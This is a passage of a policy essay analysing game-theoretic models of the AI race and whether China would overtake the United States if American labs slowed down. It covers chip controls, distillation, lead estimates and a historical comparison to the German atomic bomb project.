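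Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Staying behind gives it *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be perfectly safe.

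This is the mathematical version of Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead allows more safety, and it shows that less hostility would too. Adding teams increases the danger because it shrinks the leader's average lead. If capabilities are drawn at random from the same range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range when two teams compete and a sixth when five do. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's positions. A follower that knows it is just behind knows exactly how much safety to give up, and the leader has to give up some in response. Openness alone may therefore not calm a race.

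However, every team in this model must race. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a hated rival, which rules out the possibility that worries Amodei and Sanders most.

### Does a bigger catastrophe make restraint more attractive?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, let each country choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. A country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

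(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt when *c* is the larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If, for example, *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 2, and a mutual slow pace is stable whenever the shared cost exceeds 2.

But slowing down alone is never the better choice in this model, however large *c* becomes, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the same shared cost whether or not it accelerates too. The same thing happens in the worked example if the chance of catastrophe stays at 10% when both countries race. Racing against a racer then gives −0.45 − 0.1*L*, while pausing gives −1.8 − 0.1*L*. The 0.1*L* term cancels, so the upper threshold of 14 disappears, while the lower one stays at 9.

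So whether a country can gain by holding back when its rival does not depends heavily on whether a second racer adds danger. Abraham and colleagues say that changing their assumption on this point would change the game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, makes the same assumption because its author, who teaches philosophy, supposes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In a comment below the essay, the author accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing might be best whatever the rival did.

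I think the right assumption depends on the harm. If the first superintelligence decides the outcome of the race at once, a second racer may add little danger. But failures like the attack on Hugging Face happen before anyone has won, so each country's systems add their own danger. For those failures, the assumption behind the upper threshold fits better.

The essay mainly argues against Hunter Ash, who is openly hostile to the AI safety movement. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but on the safety movement's own view, building AGI is the same as firing it. If a rival built AGI in secret and managed to control it, the other side would have no way to retaliate. He concluded that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The essay responds that this figure depends on how bad doom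 is. If doom is *L* times as bad as victory is good, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% if doom is only as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. This answers Ash's calculation but not his point about secrecy, since a secret programme that could win outright is a good reason for a country to demand a lot of trust before it pauses.

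Trust is easier to build over time, and Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and the countries earn some return on ordinary AI progress in the meantime. A country can threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival ever does. When AGI is a long way off, this threat can sustain restraint, provided both countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by speeding up together. They may not, since AI companies make money by releasing better models sooner. When AGI is close, the threat weakens, because a cheater may win before the punishment hurts. If Amodei is right that progress has sped up drastically, agreements based on reputation are getting harder to sustain. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), however, adds risks that accumulate along the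 way, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### The case that danger does not deter

The most pessimistic result comes from the theory of investment under uncertainty. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and *D* the cost of a disaster to each country. If the winner takes everything, the first country to deploy expects

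π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. When a country compares these, the disaster term cancels. It prefers to deploy first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, and the size of the disaster makes no difference.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1 and a disaster costs each country 20. Each country wants to go first once AGI is worth more than 1.25. But the winner expects to be better off than if nobody had AGI only when it is worth more than 6.25, and the two countries together benefit only above 11.25. Between 1.25 and 6.25, each country would rush to deploy AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the disaster gets worse.

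Tan concludes from this that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself, because it would change governments' estimates of *D* but not the winner's prize. He also concludes that a country that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, that reason is worth 2 in the example, which is enough to make it deploy an AGI with no economic value. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman. By the same formula, a country that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let it go first, though Tan doesn't dwell on this.

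The cancellation happens because each country in the model can only lead or follow. The countries can't wait together, because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as "the default". He says this is the main difference between his model and RAND's, which describes the time before a race begins. In terms of the worked example, he removes the possibility that the rival pauses and assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so racing is always the better choice. Because the model assumes that the rival will race, its result isn't evidence that the rival will. The result does show that describing the catastrophe more vividly won't change the mind of a government that is convinced its rival will race and believes that only the first AGI matters.

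Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead. A developer could deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to make the private decision match the interests of both countries. He admits this is impossible for the worst cases, though smaller deposits would still deter. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example above, the loser would need about 44% of it, and that share approaches half as the disaster grows. Someone with power over both racers would have to enforce either remedy. Congress could do so by statute for two American companies, but no one has that power over the United States and China, so they would need a treaty.

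### When the prize itself creates the danger

The models discussed so far treat the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe as separate numbers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that they are linked. For the sake of argument, it starts from the assumptions of those who support racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

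The advantage could be decisive only if it arrived as a sudden leap, since other states could match gradual progress, and only if it overcame an opponent's nuclear deterrent. Developers would also find a sudden leap the hardest to control. The preventive attack discussed earlier becomes rational too, since a nuclear power that saw its deterrent about to fail might gamble that a war begun with cyberattacks or conventional weapons would stay limited. A racing state could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but that contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. It could work in secret, but the scale of the project makes secrecy unlikely. Its rivals might hold off because they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the state's own victory would be far from certain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma",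 another name for a stag hunt.

Suppose that racing in the worked example also brings a 10% risk of a war as costly as the AI catastrophe, so that the total risk is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. The lower threshold then falls from 9 to 4, and the upper one from 14 to 12.5. Racing alone becomes much less tempting, which makes an agreement easier to keep. But racing against a rival that also races is nearly as attractive as before, so the danger of war gives a country little more reason to hold back if its rival has refused an agreement.

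Katzke and Futerman's argument is aimed at people who expect a sudden and decisive victory. It does not apply to politicians who only want American technology to stay ahead in general, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this was still the dominant view in Washington when they wrote at the end of 2024.

### The Leuven model and its four cases

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. The researchers are mainly from KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper has not yet passed peer review. The model has four variables: the capability gap between the leader and the follower, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about who would succeed, and the cost of losing control,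 on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. In the model, a country that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

The variables determine which of four cases the countries are in. The table gives the range of costs calculated from the paper's formulas for each case when the winner takes all and uncertainty is low. The gap between the countries is measured on the same scale as the benefit of racing, which is 0.15, so a lead of 0.2 is slightly more than a country can gain by cutting corners.

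| Case | What the countries do | Cost of losing control, if they are level | Cost of losing control, if the leader is 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not arise | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

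Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which evenly matched countries can trust each other, from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win has a similar effect. It also reduces the cost at which both pause without needing trust, from 8.9 to 2.2. Countries that are unsure who would win have less to gain from cutting corners.

Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, applied these cases to Amodei's essay. He called it a "Subversion document" because Amodei assumes that China will keep racing while America slows, and relies on export controls to keep China behind. Sinha objected that, in the model, Subversion ends when the follower's estimate of the danger rises, not when its supply of chips falls. He is right, and a wider lead even slightly increases the follower's incentive to race. But it also makes the follower's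 racing less dangerous. With a lead of 0.2, a racing follower beats a paused leader 38% of the time, and with a lead of 0.5 only 3% of the time. Since only the winner can cause a catastrophe in this model, the total risk falls from about 6% to less than 0.5%. Slowing down while widening the lead is therefore a coherent plan within the model.

Sinha's other criticism is stronger. Trump claims that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claims that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Both claims assume the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for any agreement.

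In the Leuven model, a country can benefit from pausing even against a racing rival, but this result depends on the assumption that a paused country can still win. When the countries are level, the paused country beats a racing rival 18% of the time, and its victory prevents the catastrophe that the rival might have caused. If both pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and controls it perfectly, so the model's moratorium is really a slower and completely safe race. If a paused country could never win, the harm from catastrophe would cancel out of the choice between racing and pausing, as it does in Tan's model, and no danger would be large enough to justify pausing alone.

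Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence of how high the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe the cost to be, which is what matters. According to Sinha, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay.

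### What the models leave out

Every model here has two players, except "Racing to the Precipice", which allows several teams, and each player is treated as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that a president facing an election every four years may prefer a short-term gain to the nation's long-term interest. A leader's payoffs can also differ from the public's. Katzke and Futerman warn that superintelligence would give the people who controlled it enormous power at home, which could make victory worth more to them than to their fellow citizens. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that an ageing ruler might hope the technology would save him from dying. Such a ruler might put *L* below 9 when most citizens would put it far above 14.

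In the models, both countries also have the same beliefs about the danger, except in Tan's case of a country that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. If America thinks that *L* is 15 and China thinks that it is 5, America should pause and China will race, even though they are equally capable. If evidence persuaded China to raise its estimate to 12, it would match the American pause. This is a reason to share information about AI accidents with Beijing, a proposal that Sinha says gets one sentence in Amodei's essay.

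The models also assume a single prize that one country wins once. Abraham and colleagues note that followers may benefit from a leader's work, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Either would make coming first less valuable. The loser might also keep building after the race, and its system could cause a catastrophe too. That would strengthen the case for restraint, because the danger from both racers would count.

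For legislators, the most serious omission may be the lack of a middle option. Roussel and colleagues expect that a policy of developing AI with more attention to safety would be rational in some narrow range of circumstances. In the worked example, the range is wide. Suppose a country faces a racing rival and adopts a testing law that halves the danger from its own systems, so that the total risk is 15% instead of 20%. The law also reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. It now expects

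0.85 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2) − 0.15*L* = −0.68 − 0.15*L*.

The testing law is better than racing without limits if *L* is above 5.6, and better than pausing if *L* is below 22.4. So when *L* is 10, a country should reject a unilateral pause but still adopt the testing law, even though its rival does nothing. If the law slowed the country more and reduced its chance of winning to 25%, it would be the best choice only when *L* was between 13.3 and 14.8. The case for such a limit therefore depends on how much of the lead it uses up for each point of risk it removes, which legislators can influence when they draft the law.

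## If the United States held back, would China keep going and overtake it?

The argument that "the enemy will do it anyway" tends to treat two questions as one: whether Chinese laboratories would keep improving their models at the same speed if American ones slowed down, and whether they would then overtake them. How much of its lead the United States would lose by limiting AI depends on both. A laboratory can follow closely by copying the leader, but once it catches up, it has to make advances on its own.

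ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, analyzed both questions in December 2026. It concluded that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, which strengthens the case for regulating AI without waiting for an agreement with China. Whether that is right depends mostly on how large the lead is and where it comes from.

### How far ahead is the United States?

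Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. Since 2023 every model with the top score has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI gave Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, a score of 145, with a plausible range from 140 to 153. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December, scored 152, with a range from 149 to 157. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from the scores exactly how far apart the models are.

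The gap also changes over time. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, the kind most leading Chinese laboratories publish, had trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January. NDTV reports that a study by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI, found a similar narrowing, from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months.

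By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the gap could reach nine months. On another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Part of that difference arose because the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

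All these figures are based on models' public release dates, so they probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead.

A gap in months can also mislead in the other direction. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the backward gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as China's best model is now, from the forward gap, which is how long China will need to match today's best American model. The forward gap will be shorter if Chinese models are improving faster. The delay also need not reflect weaker research. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes much of it to access to training data. Chinese laboratories buy new data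 only after American buyers' exclusive rights run out, and then need time to use it.

### Where the lead comes from

Most of the American lead comes from chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. ChinaTalk explains that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months.

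The observed lead is only about 6.5 months, rather than 13. The Institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two figures agree, since four times as many chips is two doublings, which are worth 6.5 months.

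A laboratory distils a model by sending it a huge number of questions, recording the answers and, where it can, the reasoning, and training its own model to imitate them. Frontier American developers have no stronger model to imitate, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This uses far more computing power than distillation. Techniques of this kind take up more than half of American companies' computing power, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

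Imitation can work very well. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because distillation is only one way of following. Chinese laboratories can also buy training material months later for much less than American companies paid for it, read about techniques that American companies have already shown to work, or steal secrets. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within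 seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

Other people in the industry think distillation matters less. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. He adds that China has plenty of experts who could write training data, and suspects that its laboratories distil because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concludes that the campaigns Anthropic has described had very mixed effects. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* supports government action against distillation, but acknowledges that imitation does not always improve the model being trained.

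The estimate of 16 times as much computing power is also open to question. Just Security cites an October 2025 analysis by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which found that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio of 5.3 predicts a lead of about eight months. This is close to the lead Epoch AI observes, so there is almost no difference left for copying to explain. The Federal Reserve compares whole countries and the Institute for Progress compares leading laboratories, so both figures could be right, but the estimate of how much China depends on copying changes a good deal with the ratio used.

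China's steady lag behind the United States in AI is weak evidence that it depends on copying American work. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a constant delay of a few months looks more like repeated copying than independent invention. But a constant gap in computing power would also produce a constant delay.

Statements by Chinese executives are better evidence, because they have no reason to exaggerate their reliance on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reasoned that copying could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to "truly surpass" American models, according to a Chinese report relayed in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, warned in 2024 that unless China closed the gap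 between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower."

Events since the summer of 2026 provide a partial test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious users, and Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. In November a new American rule made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that rented chips had supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu is behind schedule on its next flagship model. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer,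 who said the company's major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power.

These delays show that Chinese progress depends heavily on American chips or American models, but the two restrictions came too close together to show which matters more. If the Institute for Progress is right about distillation and the blocks hold, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months. ChinaTalk is not sure they will. Resellers in China provide access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries. Companies can also hide a model's reasoning more easily than its actions, since a customer who uses it to write software can still see every edit and test it makes. Chinese laboratories seem to have copied coding skills more than any others. These skills worry safety researchers most, because a model that codes well can break into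 computers or help build its successor.

### How long a slowdown could the lead cover?

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American limit. The first restricts the inputs to AI development, for example by capping companies' computing power or their use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to remove a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability needs several times more computing power than the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect.

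The table applies the rate of 3.25 months per doubling to cuts of different sizes, assuming that copying keeps recovering half of the lead.

| Share of computing power American laboratories give up | Remaining advantage | Lead if China could not copy | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
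| Nine tenths | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

A cap that stays in place while China's computing power grows would cost more every month. So would any other rule that holds American progress below its usual pace. Suppose American progress falls to a fraction *r* of that pace, while Chinese laboratories, if they relied only on their own chips, would start 13 months behind and keep advancing as fast as before. They draw level after *t* months, when

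*t* − 13 = *rt*, which gives *t* = 13 / (1 − *r*).

China would draw level in 26 months if the United States slowed to half speed, and in 13 months if it halted completely. Either way, the United States would by then have delayed its own progress by 13 months. Copying does not change this result, because it brings China closer but does not put it ahead. Amodei wrote that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without being overtaken. On these figures, the relevant lead is the 13 months that chips would give, twice the 6.5 months visible on public tests.

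Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and 13 months would cover the lower end of that. But officials would have to watch the visible lead shrink from the start, from 6.5 months to 3.5 after a year at half speed.

The budget could also be much smaller, about eight months on the Federal Reserve's ratio. The calculation also treats every month of progress as equal, which would be wrong if AI systems began to speed up AI research dramatically. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training. If American companies had to stop automating their research while Chinese ones continued, the American lead could shrink by more than any amount in the table.

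In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building but must test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese laboratory matches it by July. If a law required six months of testing, the American release would move to July. A Chinese laboratory that had to copy the model would then finish the following January, and the American lead would grow from six months to twelve. A laboratory that could match the model without copying it would still finish in July. The American company would still have built its model six months earlier, but both models would reach the public in the same month.

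According to ChinaTalk, a release delay would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese AI, and might widen it. American companies would lose some revenue during the delay, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors. The delay would protect the public from misuse of a new model and give the developer time to fix flaws. It would do much less to protect against a system that escaped its developer's control during testing, because capabilities inside the company would grow as fast as before.

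### What ordinary safety rules cost

Legislators have mostly considered rules that would cost much less than either scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* examines two state bills and a proposed federal one, which would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for abilities that could kill many people, and report the results. It estimates that the tests might cost a company $25 million, while training a flagship model may soon cost $25 billion or more. People who work at AI companies told the blog that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. Outside audits and tracking devices on chips might add another 1%. An American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

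At 3.25 months per doubling, a 2% rise in the cost of training shortens the lead by about three days, and a 20% rise shortens it by less than a month. These figures come from a blogger's informal conversations, and they cover rules that only ask a company to test and report. A rule that made companies wait for a regulator's approval could set them back far more through delay than through expense. Astral Codex Ten warns that a different kind of regulation, such as Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated decisions, could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI at all, and that America's advantage in chips would not make up for that.

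The blog calls it odd that some opponents of safety rules favour selling advanced chips to China. It estimates that unrestricted sales could shrink the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold, which at the same rate would shorten the lead by more than seven months. Some safety rules might even protect the lead. California's law, for instance, requires large developers to report how they secure their models against theft.

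### Would Beijing choose to slow down?

China's laboratories might also slow down because their government wanted them to. That is unlikely if China's leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, but there is little evidence that they do. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials, think tanks and AI companies developed the story of a winner-takes-all race with China, and began to treat China as the main danger around 2021 and 2022. The essay describes the companies building China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military.

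The essay opposes American chip controls, so it has a reason to play down the threat. Astral Codex Ten supports the controls but takes a similar view of China's aims. It describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts models a year or two behind America's and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. In its view, the Chinese, with exceptions such as Liang of DeepSeek, do not really believe in superintelligence. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that China's national AI programmes aim to spread the technology through manufacturing, health care, education and government. He added that the military and security agencies have also long wanted AI.

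Beijing's conduct fits this account better than it fits an all-out race. In January the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips. To protect its own chip industry, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying them. If Beijing had expected superintelligence within a couple of years and thought it would decide who ruled the world, it would probably have let them buy the chips.

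However, a country can keep going without aiming at superintelligence. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China almost certainly has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China's smaller AI companies make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money, and an American slowdown would not remove that pressure.

In its hostile reply to Amodei, the Chinese foreign ministry gave no sign that Beijing would hold back in return. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that Amodei and his critics in Washington both want to contain China. One, the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Speaker Johnson likewise suspects China of wanting others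 to slow down while it continues.

Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Those measures make it easier for Beijing to believe that the slowdown is a tactic, so forcing Chinese laboratories to slow down may make them less likely to agree to it.

Beijing could still restrict AI for domestic reasons. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and security. Those rules do not cap how capable a model may become, but a dangerous enough model might lead Beijing to adopt stricter ones. In the United States, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the White House to control the release of frontier models much more closely. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said in June that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*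 asks whether China's leaders would then license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows.

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI. It could help each government learn how the other would respond to a limit, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

### The case for expecting China to overtake

Some well-placed people expect the gap to close soon. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", although he wants permission to sell China more chips. Elon Musk, who has no such interest, predicted in June that by early 2027 a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model available. That month Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the free Chinese model GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley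 by matching Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that a model carries out on its own.

The best numerical argument for overtaking comes from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, take 4.4 months to match the best closed ones. Mozilla measured models by the length of task they can complete half the time, and found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 15 months, around the end of 2027. If American progress slowed to half speed and open models kept their pace, overtaking would take about seven months.

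Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. A follower's progress while copying also does not show how fast it would advance if it were leading. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying and distilling help a laboratory with few chips to follow, but that it can overtake only by innovating faster itself. ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect that, since laboratories with more chips can run more experiments. Those who expect China to overtake the United States need to explain why it would innovate faster with fewer chips. If American companies stopped completely, however, China would need only time to overtake them.

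China is trying to end its chip shortage, but it faces problems with software and memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are closing the gap on paper, but that the software for running them is buggy and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese companies will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make a type of fast memory chip that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of those chips are usable.

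Smuggling can make up part of the shortage. In one case described by 80,000 Hours, a network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move chips worth at least $160 million. But enforcement has an effect. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

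Theft of a leading model would undermine the calculation above more than smuggling would, because the 13 months would offer no protection. A model could be stolen whether or not the United States slows down, but a stolen model would stay current for longer during a slowdown.

Time generally favours China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the American advantage in chips to be decisive if AI begins to improve itself within a few years, but says China will be in a strong position if this happens only in the 2030s. A one-year delay would leave most of that advantage in place, but a ten-year pause would not unless China joined it.

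In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian answers several other reasons for fearing that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity is useless for AI without advanced chips. China also trains many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. As for data, only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same text.

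China could still lead in using AI. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Wide use brings income and influence, and a slightly weaker model that runs in thousands of factories and drones may be worth more than a better one that only answers questions. But a limit on training frontier models would leave American companies free to deploy existing ones, so the risk of falling behind in use is mainly a reason to be careful with rules on how people use AI.

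Several people in Washington told Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, that they wanted a larger US lead over China before they would be comfortable with a slowdown, but none had a clear answer when she asked how large. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 if the government closes the gaps in chip controls and stops distillation, although Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Unless officials say in advance how many months would be enough, they can give the same reason for not slowing down with a two-year lead as they do with a seven-month lead.

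## What did rivals do when countries held back from dangerous weapons and technologies?

Nobody can observe how China would respond to an American limit on AI until America imposes one, but governments have faced similar choices over weapons and aircraft, and in several cases historians have since learned what the rival was doing. Sometimes a country built the weapon because it feared its rival. In other cases the country stopped, and its rival could stop too, continue openly or cheat.

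### The German atomic bomb

The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared above all that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb research at the University of Chicago, warned that German bombs could be falling on America in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have its own. He had seen no intelligence on the German project, but assumed that German scientists knew what his own knew and had started earlier.

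That same month Germany decided against a crash programme. Belfield and Ruhl explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments chief, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other arms. So the American project moved from research to production at about the time Germany dropped out.

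The Americans took more than two years to be sure that the German project was going nowhere. British intelligence had reached that conclusion by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept it while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. His doubt was reasonable, because an agent who finds no secret programme may have missed it. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that followed the troops into Europe, did not find documents he considered irrefutable until November 1944, at Strasbourg, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Germans were also wrong about the Allies. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how ten captured German physicists believed they were far ahead until they heard the news from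 Hiroshima.

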